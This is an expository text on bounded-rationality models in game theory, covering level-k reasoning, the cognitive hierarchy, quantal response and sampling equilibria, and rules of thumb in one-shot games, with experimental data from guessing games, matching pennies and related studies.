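The students who tried to undercut the other player by one in the 11–20 game thought a few steps ahead and stopped. In several models that build on this habit, players still choose a best response, but they predict what others will do using a short chain of reasoning instead of equilibrium.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Even if everyone picked 100, the target would be only 66.7, so nobody has a reason to go higher than that. If nobody goes above 66.7, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit towards 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

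In level-k models, players reason only a few steps. A level-0 player follows a simple non-strategic rule, such as picking a number at random, and these guesses average 50. A level-k player best-responds to a crowd of level-(k−1) players, so level 1 guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2 and level 3 guesses 14.8.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with 67 people in groups of 15 to 18. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody guessed 0. Almost half of the guesses were between 30 and 37 or between 20 and 25, with few between those ranges, and at most a tenth corresponded to three or more steps of reasoning. The best guess would have been about 25, so a player who guessed the equilibrium would have lost. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, the guesses clustered around 25 and 12.5, as the same reasoning predicts.

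The groups played three more rounds, and their guesses fell. One group's average went from 39.7 to 16.7. But the players did not reason more deeply as they went on. The most common depth in every round was two steps, measured from the previous round's average.

Thousands of people later played the game in newspaper contests, where they had a week or two to think. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared three of these contests.

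| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times (UK) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| Expansión (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

In all three contests, the most popular numbers were 33, 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. The researchers found no reader whose comments described stopping after exactly four steps. The Financial Times may have pushed guesses down by printing an example in which 20 won. In 2005, a contest in the Danish newspaper Politiken drew 19,196 people, whose average guess was in the low thirties.

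### A mixture of levels

A level-3 player believes that everyone else is at level 2, although half of the people around her may be at level 0 or 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that a player who takes *k* steps knows the relative numbers of people who take fewer. She ignores the possibility that anyone thinks as far as she does. The share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution,

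$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where τ is the average number of steps. Under this formula, the ratio of *k*-step to (*k*−1)-step players is τ/*k*, so each further step is rarer relative to the one before. Camerer and colleagues justify this by the growing strain on working memory.

With τ = 1.5, a two-step player believes that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7.

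| Steps | Share of players | Beliefs about the others | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | None | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | All at level 0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40% at level 0, 60% at level 1 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 28% at level 0, 41% at level 1, 31% at level 2 | 23.9 |
| 4 or more | 7% | Close to the true shares | 22.3 to 22.8 |

Level-k guesses approach 0 as *k* rises, but the guesses in this table level off at about 22.3. The deepest thinkers have nearly correct beliefs about the group, whose average is 33.5, so their guesses are close to the winning number. With τ at 1.5, the hierarchy therefore cannot explain the many newspaper readers who chose the equilibrium. A τ of 3 reproduces the newspapers' overall average of 23, but it predicts that the most common guess would be 24, and the actual one was 1.

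The estimated τ also varies a great deal between groups of people playing the guessing game.

| Players | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Caltech students | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

In 60 other games, the median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for predicting play in a new game.

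The hierarchy can also explain why equilibrium sometimes predicts well. Suppose a market has room for a certain share of a large population. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 if there isn't, and people who stay out earn 0.5. In equilibrium, the share who enter matches the room available. In experiments, players come close to this on their first attempt, even though they can't communicate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic".

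If τ = 1.5 and the market has room for 30 per cent of players, 36 per cent enter. Half of the level-0 players enter. Level-1 players expect half of the population to enter, so they stay out. Level-2 players expect only 20 per cent to enter, so they enter. Players at higher levels expect too many entrants and stay out. With room for 10 per cent, 11 per cent enter, and with room for 70 per cent, 64 per cent do. Entry stays close to capacity without coordination because players who think further offset the choices of those who think less. The small errors also match the experiments, where too many people enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

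A game can have several equilibria, but the hierarchy gives a single prediction because it starts at level 0 and works upwards. Suppose that each member of a group earns 1 by cooperating if everyone else cooperates too, and nothing otherwise, while not cooperating always earns 0.4. Everyone cooperating and nobody cooperating are both equilibria. A level-1 player assumes that each of the others cooperates with probability one half. In a pair, she therefore cooperates, because her expected payoff is 0.5. In a group of three, the chance that both of the others cooperate is only one in four, so she takes the 0.4. Higher-level players make the same choices as level-1 players in both cases. In experiments, larger groups end up in the worse equilibrium more often.

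### Who is level 0?

All of these predictions depend on the average guess assumed for level 0. A guess of 22.2 could come from a level-2 player who starts from 50 or a level-1 player who starts from 33.3. Any guess up to 66.7 is a level-1 reply to some starting average, so a theorist who chooses level 0 after seeing the data can explain nearly any guess.

Camerer and colleagues call their random level 0 a "placeholder assumption", and they ran into this problem themselves. In three games from an earlier experiment, many people chose an equilibrium action that can't be reached by any number of reasoning steps from random play. The model failed badly in these games, and they left them out when they estimated a common τ for that experiment. They suggested that having some level-0 players choose the equilibrium action would solve the problem, but they give no reason for this change beyond these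 three games.

The objection is weaker when a single level 0 works across many games. Nagel started from 50 for every target she tried. She also tested a start of 100, where the argument for the equilibrium begins. With a target of two-thirds, the guesses did not cluster at 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, as that start predicts. In other games, the choice of level 0 hardly matters. In the 11–20 game, a level-1 player asks for 19 whether she expects the other player to ask for 20 or to pick at random.

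The assumption about level 0 matters a lot in the Traveler's Dilemma, where both players receive the lower of their two claims and the one who claimed more pays a transfer to the other. In an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001, claims ran from 180 to 300. The lowest claim is again the only equilibrium, whatever the transfer, but about 80 per cent of players claimed close to 180 when the transfer was 180, and about 80 per cent claimed close to 300 when it was 5. If level 0 picks at random, a level-1 player claims 180 in the first case and about 290 in the second, so one step of reasoning explains both results. If level 0 claims 300, a level-1 player claims 299 in both cases, so the model fits the results only if players reasoned many more steps when the transfer was large.

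### Choosing how far to think

In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2016), Alaoui and Penta favour the idea that people think further when more is at stake. In their model, each further step of reasoning takes effort, which depends on the player's ability and the kind of game, and has a value, which depends on the payoffs. The player stops when the next step is not worth the effort.

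Suppose the first five steps of reasoning take 2, 3, 5, 4 and 1 units of effort, and each step is worth 4 units to the player. She stops after two steps because the third takes more effort than it is worth, even though the fifth would take only 1 unit. If each step is worth 5 units, she takes the third step too. The later steps are easier, perhaps because she has seen the pattern, and she continues to the equilibrium.

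The player only ever considers the next step, so she doesn't face the regress of deciding how to decide. This works because Alaoui and Penta assume how she values a step she has not yet taken. They describe the comparison of costs and values as a representation of her reasoning, not a calculation she performs.

The model also distinguishes the number of steps a player can reason from the number she uses. A player who could take five steps but believes that her opponent takes only one will act as a level-2 player. If she thinks her opponent is more sophisticated than she is, she uses all five.

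Alaoui and Penta tested these predictions on 120 students in Barcelona, using a version of the 11–20 game in which two players who make the same request each get 10 extra tokens, which makes 11 the equilibrium. They raised the bonus for undercutting by exactly one from 20 tokens to 80, and varied what players knew about their opponents. They labelled half the students by subject, as "maths and sciences" or "humanities", and the other half by their score on a logic test, as "high" or "low".

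| Average request | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths or high-score students against their own group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Maths or high-score students against the other group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Humanities or low-score students against their own group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities or low-score students against the other group | 16.8 | 15.6 |

Requests fell in every comparison when the bonus rose, as the model predicts. The evidence that players adjust to their opponents is weaker. With the small bonus, the maths and high-score students undercut a little less against the other group, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The difference was clearer when they played against a number that a student from the other group had chosen when facing someone from that same group. With the large bonus, there was no clear pattern. The humanities and low-score students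 played the same way against everyone.

These students also made lower requests than the supposedly more sophisticated group, so a low request may not be a good measure of how deeply someone has thought. A larger bonus can also lower requests without any extra reasoning. Suppose a player thinks the other player will ask for 20 with probability 0.48 and for 18 with probability 0.52. With a bonus of 20 tokens, asking for 19 earns her 28.6 on average and asking for 17 earns her 27.4. With a bonus of 80, asking for 19 earns 57.4 and asking for 17 earns 58.6, so she switches to 17 although her beliefs about the other player have not changed.

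Camerer and colleagues found a similar effect of stakes in a guessing game with an equilibrium of 72. The estimated τ was about twice as high when players could earn $4 a round as when they could earn $1.

### Looking a few moves ahead

When players take turns, they can limit their reasoning by looking only a few moves ahead. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed that a computer could play chess this way. The computer lists its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to a fixed depth. It gives each resulting position a rough score, works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best-scoring move, and plays the first move of the line this produces. After the opponent replies, it starts again. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players of all strengths think in much the same way, but that stronger players are better at judging positions and choosing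 which lines to follow.

Looking only a little way ahead can greatly improve a player's score. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, a player who considers only the current round always defects and earns 14 points, while one who also considers the next round finds the best response and earns 32.

In 1995, the economist Philippe Jehiel defined an equilibrium with limited foresight for repeated games in which two players take turns to move. Each player forecasts play over a fixed number of coming moves and chooses the action that does best over those moves. In equilibrium these forecasts must be correct, whereas level-k players can have wrong beliefs.

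In *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018) drop the requirement that players' forecasts be correct. A player who looks *k* moves ahead assumes that the next player to move looks only *k* − 1 moves ahead, much as a level-k player assumes that the others are one level below her. A player who looks one move ahead best-responds to the current situation. Mirrokni and colleagues asked how good the outcome is for the players as a group, both when they settle down and when they keep adjusting.

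| Game | Looking one move ahead | Looking further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Auctions for advertising slots | Can be arbitrarily bad | With two moves, the best possible if bidders expect the worst next move, and within a constant factor of it if they expect a random one |
| Two firms choosing output | The standard equilibrium | With two moves, 12.5% more output and 5.5% more total surplus |
| Drivers on roads where delay rises in proportion to traffic | Total delay within a constant factor of the minimum | The same kind of guarantee |
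| Sharing resources, where players earn at least what they add to the total | Can be very poor | Can be very poor |
| Sharing resources, where players earn exactly what they add to the total | Within a constant factor of the best | Can be arbitrarily bad with two moves |
| *n* players sharing the cost of a common route | Can cost *n* times the minimum | With *k* moves, at most *n*/*k* times the minimum |

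In the output game, suppose the price is 1 minus the firms' total output and production is free. Firms that look one move ahead each produce 1/3. A firm that looks two moves ahead expects its rival to cut output in response to an increase, so it produces more. When both firms reason this way, each produces 3/8. Buyers gain from the lower price, but each firm's profit falls from 0.111 to 0.094 because its rival does not cut output as expected.

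Foresight helps in the cost-sharing game because a player can expect others to follow her. Suppose ten people share a route that costs €100, so each pays €10, and another route costs €12. A player who looks one move ahead stays, because she would pay the whole €12 if she switched. A player who looks two moves ahead sees that the next person to choose would then pay €6 by following her or about €11 by staying. She expects that person to follow, which would reduce her own share to €6, so she switches.

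In one of the resource-sharing games, looking ahead leaves the players much worse off. Two players each choose B, T or G. Their total value is 1,000 if both choose G and 12 if both choose B. A player who looks two moves ahead and cares only about her payoff after the other's reply expects 6 from B, 4 from T and 5 from G. Both players therefore choose B and stay there. Either could earn 991 at once by switching to T, but she expects the other player to reply with G, which would leave her with 4.

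### What limited reasoning saves

When the payoffs are written out in a table, computing a level-2 strategy takes two rounds of multiplying and comparing. If both players have 1,000 actions, each round takes about a million multiplications. Finding an equilibrium of the same game is PPAD-complete, because the players' strategies must be best responses to each other. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models don't require this mutual consistency.

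However, the quick answer may be far from an equilibrium. Consider the potential game where each player sets one variable to true or false and incurs a penalty whenever all three variables in a condition are equal. Finding a pure equilibrium of this game is PLS-complete. Against players who toss coins, "true" and "false" carry the same expected penalty. Level-1 players are therefore indifferent, and if they too choose at random, so do the players at every higher level.

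In level-k models, every player above level 0 still chooses an exact best response, so these models do not help when a single reply is already hard to compute. A level-1 newcomer who knows the existing network must still find a smallest dominating set. Random play at level 0 can even make the reply harder to compute. In the auction construction where each rival tosses a coin between "true" and "false" bids, the rivals behave just like level-0 players with two options, and computing a level-1 bidder's exact reply to them is PP-hard. Alaoui and Penta's cost of reasoning does not solve this problem, because it covers steps of thinking about the opponent and assumes that the player can compute her best responses. They chose the 11–20 game partly because its best responses are easy to find.

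Looking a fixed number of moves ahead makes generalised chess feasible, since the number of positions to examine is then polynomial in the size of the board. That number still grows quickly with depth. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead means examining 900 positions, and looking six ahead means examining 729 million. If a player has exponentially many options for a single move, as the newcomer does when choosing links, looking even one move ahead is too hard.

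People also miss best responses that are easy to compute. In a two-person guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 is a best response to any guess and everyone above level 0 should choose it. Camerer and colleagues tried this game with 24 students at Pasadena City College, who guessed 54.2 on average and 50 most often. Among 24 Caltech students, the most common guess was 0, but the average was 21.7. Zeros are more common with two players than with three, but far less common than the cognitive hierarchy model predicts.

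## What if players respond with errors, or learn from a few samples?

Level-k players may misjudge their opponents, but they always choose an exact best response to what they expect. Quantal response equilibrium and sampling equilibrium drop the assumption of exact best responses. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones. In a sampling equilibrium, each player tries every action a few times and keeps the one that did best. In both, as in Nash equilibrium, players respond to how the others actually behave.

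### Choosing better actions more often

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took statistical models of individual choice and applied them to games. In the most common version, the logit, a player whose *m* actions have expected payoffs $u_1,\dots,u_m$ chooses action *j* with probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\lambda u_j}}{e^{\lambda u_1}+\dots+e^{\lambda u_m}}.$$

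The precision λ measures how strongly payoffs guide her. If λ is zero, she chooses every action equally often, and as λ grows she comes closer to a best response. With λ = 1.5, she is $e^{1.5}$ (about 4.5) times as likely to choose an action as one that pays 1 less. The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff, so a λ of 1.5 for payoffs in euros becomes 0.015 for payoffs in cents.

Her expected payoffs depend on what the other players do, and they choose by the same formula. A set of probabilities is a quantal response equilibrium if computing everyone's expected payoffs from it and applying the formula gives the same probabilities. At least one such equilibrium always exists. As λ grows, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria, though only some of a game's Nash equilibria can be reached in this way.

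One justification for the logit formula is that people misjudge payoffs. Suppose a player's estimate of each action's payoff contains a random error, and she picks whichever action looks best. If the errors are independent and all follow the same extreme-value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, her choices follow the formula exactly.

### A price on departing from random choice

The same formula describes a player who makes no errors but finds it costly to be selective. Suppose that she chooses her probabilities to maximise

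$$\sum_j p_j u_j - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j p_j \ln (m\,p_j).$$

The second sum is the relative entropy between her mixture and a uniform one. It is zero if she chooses all *m* actions equally often, and reaches its maximum, ln *m*, if she always chooses the same one.

When she moves a little probability from action *j* to action *k*, her expected payoff rises by $u_k-u_j$ per unit of probability moved, and her cost rises by $(\ln p_k-\ln p_j)/\lambda$. At her best mixture the two must be equal, so $p_k/p_j = e^{\lambda(u_k-u_j)}$. These ratios, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, give the logit formula. She never abandons an action completely, because giving it a small enough probability saves more in cost than it loses in payoff.

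*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) explains why the cost might take this form. A player who draws options at random until she finds one in a target set needs 1/*P* draws on average, where *P* is the set's share of all options. If narrowing the search in two stages must cost as much as narrowing it in one, the cost has to be proportional to ln(1/*P*), and relative entropy follows from that. The player can also start from a habit instead of uniform choice. The theory assumes that limits on time, memory and attention all reduce to the single number λ, which is convenient but hard to check. Wolpert's *Information Theory* reaches the same equations without assuming any cost to the player. It treats the logit probabilities as the most cautious guess of an outside observer who knows how much a player earns on average but not how she plays.

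### Raising one prize in matching pennies

Suppose the row player in matching pennies wins if the coins match, and that a win pays 1 and a loss 0. Her prize for matching on heads then rises from 1 to 9. If column shows heads with probability *c*, row expects 9*c* from heads and 1 − *c* from tails, so she is indifferent at *c* = 1/10. If row shows heads with probability *r*, column expects 1 − *r* from heads and *r* from tails, so he is indifferent at *r* = 1/2. The larger prize therefore leaves row at 50 per cent heads in the Nash equilibrium and moves column from 50 per cent heads to 10 per cent.

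Quantal response players cannot behave like this. If row showed heads half the time, column's two actions would pay the same, and he would show heads half the time too. He moves towards tails only if tails pays more, which requires row to favour heads. The logit equilibrium solves

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(10c-1)}},\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(2r-1)}}.$$

With λ = 1.5, row shows heads 89 per cent of the time and column 24 per cent. Row then expects 2.14 from heads and 0.76 from tails. After the entropy cost, always choosing heads would give her 2.14 − 0.46 = 1.68, while her mixture gives her 1.99 − 0.23 = 1.76.

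### Trying each action

Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, describe a newcomer to a town who needs a route to work. She tries each road once and then always takes the one that was fastest. She may reject the best road because she tried it on the day of a baseball game. Once she has settled, she joins the traffic that the next newcomer samples. In a sampling equilibrium, the share of newcomers who settle on each action equals the share of the population already using it.

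In matching pennies with the prize of 9, row tries heads once and tails once, against separate draws from column's behaviour. Heads looks better if it wins, which happens with probability *c*. If both trials fail, which happens with probability *c*(1 − *c*), she tosses a coin. She therefore plays heads with probability *r* = *c* + *c*(1 − *c*)/2. Similar reasoning for column gives *c* = 1 − *r*. Combining the two equations gives $r^2+3r-2=0$, so *r* = (√17 − 3)/2. Row plays heads about 56 per cent of the time, and column about 44 per cent.

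With one trial of each action, only the ranking of payoffs matters, so a prize of 4 or 1,000 would give the same equilibrium as a prize of 9. With more trials, players compare total payoffs. As the number of trials grows, the equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium in any game that has only one.

Players who learn from small samples can keep using actions that are always worse than another. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples, two people each own two books. Each values her own books at 1 each and the other's at 3 each, and decides how many to give away without any promise of return. Giving nothing is best whatever the other does. But someone might try generosity when the other person happens to be generous and selfishness when the other happens to be selfish, and conclude that generosity is better. In one equilibrium, 28 per cent of people give one book and 20 per cent give both.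 Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, explicitly modelled how players try actions and settle on one, and found that even stable equilibria can include such actions.

Salant and Cherry (2020), in *Statistical Inference in Games*, study players who know their payoffs but not what others do. Each observes a few other people, estimates from them how everyone behaves, and best-responds to the estimate. Suppose each person in a large town decides whether to drive to work. Driving is worth an amount between 0 and 1 that varies evenly across people, and congestion costs every driver α⁴ when a share α of people drive. In the Nash equilibrium, α = 1 − α⁴, so about 72 per cent drive. Now suppose each person asks one colleague and assumes that everyone behaves like that colleague. People whose colleague drives expect a cost of 1 and don't drive, while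 everyone else does. Then α = 1 − α, so half of the town drives. If each person asks two colleagues, about 60 per cent drive.

The estimates are right on average, but an overestimate of traffic raises the expected cost more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Salant and Cherry prove that whenever costs curve upwards and estimates are unbiased, fewer people take the action than in the Nash equilibrium, in some cases only half as many.

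The table shows what each model predicts for matching pennies with the prize of 9. In the rows for observed choices, each player follows Salant and Cherry's procedure, using the sample average as the estimate.

| Model | Row shows heads | Column shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 10% |
| Each action tried once | 56% | 44% |
| Each action tried ten times | 62% | 14% |
| One opponent's choice observed | 50% | 50% |
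| Two opponents' choices observed | 62% | 38% |
| Logit, λ = 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| Logit, λ = 1.5 | 89% | 24% |
| Logit, λ = 10 | 61% | 10% |

Players who use more trials do not always come closer to Nash equilibrium. Row shows heads more often with ten trials than with one, although with enough trials she returns to 50 per cent.

### What people do

Jack Ochs ran this game in 1995 with prizes of 1, 4 and 9. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds against randomly chosen opponents. With a prize of 1, players in both roles chose heads about half the time. Row players chose heads more often when their prize was larger, contrary to the Nash prediction. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fitted the logit model to these data and estimated a λ of about 1.5. The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but overstates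 its size, as if people undervalued the large prize.

Risk aversion could explain this. Goeree and colleagues tested it with a different version of the game, in which each player has a safe action, paying 200 or 160, and a risky one, paying 370 or 10. In the Nash equilibrium, column players choose the risky action 53 per cent of the time, and they choose it at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium that ignores risk aversion. In the experiment, they chose it 35 per cent of the time. Sampling each action once doesn't explain the 35 per cent either. The risky action looks better exactly when its trial pays 370, so in equilibrium both players choose it half the time. Risk aversion cannot change that prediction, because it doesn't change the ranking of the four payoffs.

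Goeree and colleagues added risk aversion to the logit model. The model then fitted well, and their estimates of risk aversion were nearly the same in three sets of experiments. On their estimate for Ochs's players, a prize of 9 is worth only about 3.6 times as much as a prize of 1. But Ochs had paid in lottery tickets, which should make even risk-averse people value nine tickets at nine times one ticket. Goeree and colleagues conclude that this method of payment failed. The estimate may also reflect some other reason for undervaluing large numbers.

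### Can the model fit anything?

Quantal response equilibrium is popular largely because it fits experimental data well. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that, without restrictions on the errors, the model can reproduce any behaviour in any game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen, so a good fit may not be evidence for the model.

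Suppose option A pays 1, option B pays 2, and the player misjudges only A. She overrates it by 2 nine times in ten and underrates it by 18 one time in ten. Her errors average zero, but she chooses the worse option 90 per cent of the time. The theorem still holds if we require only that errors be independent across actions, or only that they have the same distribution for every action. The model is limited in what it can fit only if we require both, as the logit model does.

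In reply to an early draft of this criticism, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed restricting the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. An action must also become more likely when its own payoff rises, and it must be more likely than any action with a lower expected payoff. In matching pennies with the prize of 9, the last condition requires row to show heads at least half the time and column to show heads between 10 and 50 per cent of the time, which excludes four-fifths of possible outcomes.

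However, every prediction in the table above, including those of the sampling models, lies within or on the edge of the remaining fifth. The logit model can also reach any point inside it if the two players may have different values of λ. A single game is therefore a weak test, and Haile and colleagues recommend comparing games while assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same. Under the conditions of Goeree and colleagues, for instance, a larger prize must make row show heads more often and column less often, whatever the exact formula.

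Holding λ fixed across games has worked less well. Haile and colleagues cite one formal test that rejected a fixed λ and several studies in which λ had to change with the size of the payoffs or the players' experience. With λ fixed, the logit formula implies that mistakes should nearly vanish when prizes rise from a few dollars to a few hundred, but Susan Laury and Charles Holt found in 2002 that people's choices did not become less variable. A formula in which only the ratio of payoffs matters fits such choices better, but economists then have to decide which formula to use for each game. Comparisons between models can test how well a λ estimated in some games predicts play in others.

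The assumption that players have correct beliefs is also doubtful. In an experiment by the economist Evan Friedman (2019), both beliefs and actions were noisy, and people's behaviour systematically violated the model's conditions. Players in different roles misjudged their opponents in different ways, although they had all seen and played the same games. Friedman attributes this to players thinking harder about a game when their own payoffs are more lopsided.

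### What the models save

A logit player who follows the formula directly has more to compute than a player who best-responds, because she needs the expected payoff of every action and then has to turn the payoffs into probabilities. The entropy cost describes how imprecise her choice is, but it doesn't reduce the number of sums she has to compute.

Ortega and colleagues show that she can produce the same choices with less work. She draws an action at random and accepts it with probability $e^{\lambda(u-u^*)}$, where *u* is its payoff and *u\** is the highest possible payoff. If she rejects it, she draws again until she accepts one, and the accepted action has exactly the logit probabilities. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 1.5, she needs at most 4.5 draws on average, however many actions she has. But an imprecise player who considers few options rarely finds the best one. For the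 newcomer to a network where each link costs 1.5, a λ of 1.5 makes a cheapest set of links only about twice as likely as any particular set that costs 0.5 more, and there may be vastly more of these costlier sets.

The equilibrium is harder to find. Goeree and colleagues remark that the need for mutually consistent probabilities complicates the computation in all but the simplest games. The difficulty depends on λ. In a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is easy to find if λ is below 2, because each time both players apply the formula to each other's latest probabilities, their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed proportion.

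With a larger λ, the hardness of Nash equilibrium returns. Since relative entropy never exceeds ln *m*, a logit player's payoff is at most (ln *m*)/λ below that of a best response. A logit equilibrium with λ = (ln *m*)/ε is therefore an ε-equilibrium, and Aviad Rubinstein's quasi-polynomial bound applies to finding it. So the worst cases become hard even if λ grows only in proportion to ln *m*. If λ grows like a power of *m*, the problem is PPAD-hard. Zero-sum games are an exception, because a computer can approximate their logit equilibria in polynomial time.

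These are worst cases, and simple procedures often work in practice. In *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022) simulated drones that had to swap places without colliding. The drones took turns updating their logit responses to one another, and ten rounds of updating were usually enough. A drone with a higher λ than the rest flew almost straight and made the others move aside, while one with a lower λ took a detour.

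Sampling saves more work. A player who tries each of *m* actions *K* times makes *mK* trials and compares *m* totals, and she need not know the payoff rule, or even that she has opponents. This would help the bidder who had only two plans to compare but couldn't compute the exact profit of one of them, though not the newcomer, who cannot try every possible set of links. Salant and Cherry's players need to know their payoffs and compute a best response to their estimate of how others will play, so they save only the work of predicting others.

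To find a sampling equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game with *m* actions, an economist must solve *m* − 1 polynomial equations of degree *m*. Sampling avoids the difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium only when players make few trials. With roughly (ln *m*)/ε² trials or more, nearly every player ends up with an action within about ε of the best, so the equilibrium is again close to a Nash equilibrium and can be as hard to find.

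### Typical behaviour in large random games

Ichikawa (2026), in *Thermal Min-Max Games*, asks what noisy players typically do in large zero-sum games with random payoffs. Each player has a temperature, the inverse of a precision. One player commits to a mixed strategy, drawn at random with better strategies more likely, and the other replies in the same way. The model includes quantal response equilibrium and exact optimisation as special cases.

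If both players optimise exactly and have equally many actions, neither has an advantage on average. Each uses only about half of her actions, whereas a logit player with the same payoffs would use all of them. If one player has slightly more actions, her advantage grows in proportion to the difference. When payoffs vary only a little, extra precision for the player who moves second changes the average result twice as much as extra precision for the player who moves first.

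The predictions for exact optimisers come from solving two equations in two unknowns, whatever the size of the game. They closely match exact solutions of games in which one player has 200 actions, and Ichikawa also found close agreement for noisy players. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, and nobody has proved that one of its steps is valid for this model. The model's random payoffs are also independent of one another, unlike those in an auction or a road network.

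## Which rules do people use in one-shot games, and which models predict them?

A player in a one-shot game against a stranger has no earlier rounds to learn from. She has only the table of payoffs, which she can read in several ways. In the table here, Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 5, 6 | 4, 4 | 5, 2 |
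| **C** | 1, 9 | 8, 7 | 6, 3 |

Experimenters have found people using each of the following rules in games like this.

| Rule | What Row looks for | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best case (maximax) | The largest payoff of her own | A |
| Worst case (maximin) | The action whose lowest payoff is highest | B |
| Equal weighting (level 1) | The action with the highest average payoff | C |
| Social maximum | The cell with the largest total for both players | C |
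| Equality | The cell with the smallest gap between the players | B |
| Dominance-1 | The highest average after crossing out actions Column should never use | A |
| Level 2 | The best response to a Column who uses equal weighting | A |
| Pure Nash equilibrium | The cell where neither player gains by switching | A |

Left is a dominant action for Column because it pays him more than Centre or Right whatever Row does. If he sees this and plays Left, Row's best response is A, which earns her 10. The first three rules don't use Column's payoffs, so they can miss A. The worst-case rule earns her 5 and equal weighting earns her 1. The best-case rule picks A, but only by luck. If we swapped Column's payoffs for Left and Right, Right would be dominant and Row's best response would be C, but the best-case rule would still pick A and earn her 1.

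But Column may also follow a rule of thumb. If he looks for the largest total, he picks Centre, so C earns Row 8 and A earns her nothing. She can't tell from the table which rule he uses.

### A contest between ten policies

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules would fail against intelligent opponents, because "catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another". Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) tested this claim in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, using simulated players that followed one of the eight rules above, followed a level-3 rule or chose at random.

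Spiliopoulos and Hertwig used games with random payoffs and between 2 and 20 actions per player. The players' payoffs tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.5), tended to move in opposite directions (−0.5), or were unrelated. Each payoff was hidden with a fixed probability between 0 and 80 per cent, and players guessed the hidden payoffs from those they could see. Combining these settings gave 969 kinds of game. For each kind, they drew 25,000 games and had every policy play every policy, including itself.

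They scored each policy by its average payoff against all the others, its lowest payoff against any one opponent, and how well it ranked across all possible mixtures of opponents. The table gives the average payoffs and, in the last column, the lowest payoffs.

| Policy | Interests conflict | Interests unrelated | Interests align | Worst opponent, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance-1 | 16.4 | 26.1 | 40.8 | 8.2 |
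| Equal weighting | 16.0 | 25.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| Level 2 | 12.4 | 23.3 | 38.5 | −7.8 |
| Social maximum | 3.4 | 20.4 | 44.8 | 2.7 |
| Pure equilibrium | 1.9 | 18.7 | 43.1 | 2.2 |
| Worst case | 12.5 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 11.5 |
| Random choice | −4.3 | 0.9 | 7.3 | −5.4 |

Equal weighting beat equilibrium except when interests were aligned. In those games the social maximum, which is also simpler than equilibrium, did best. When interests conflict, an opponent who expects equal weighting can exploit it. Its payoff against its worst opponent in the conflict games was −23.5, while the worst-case rule earned 3.8.

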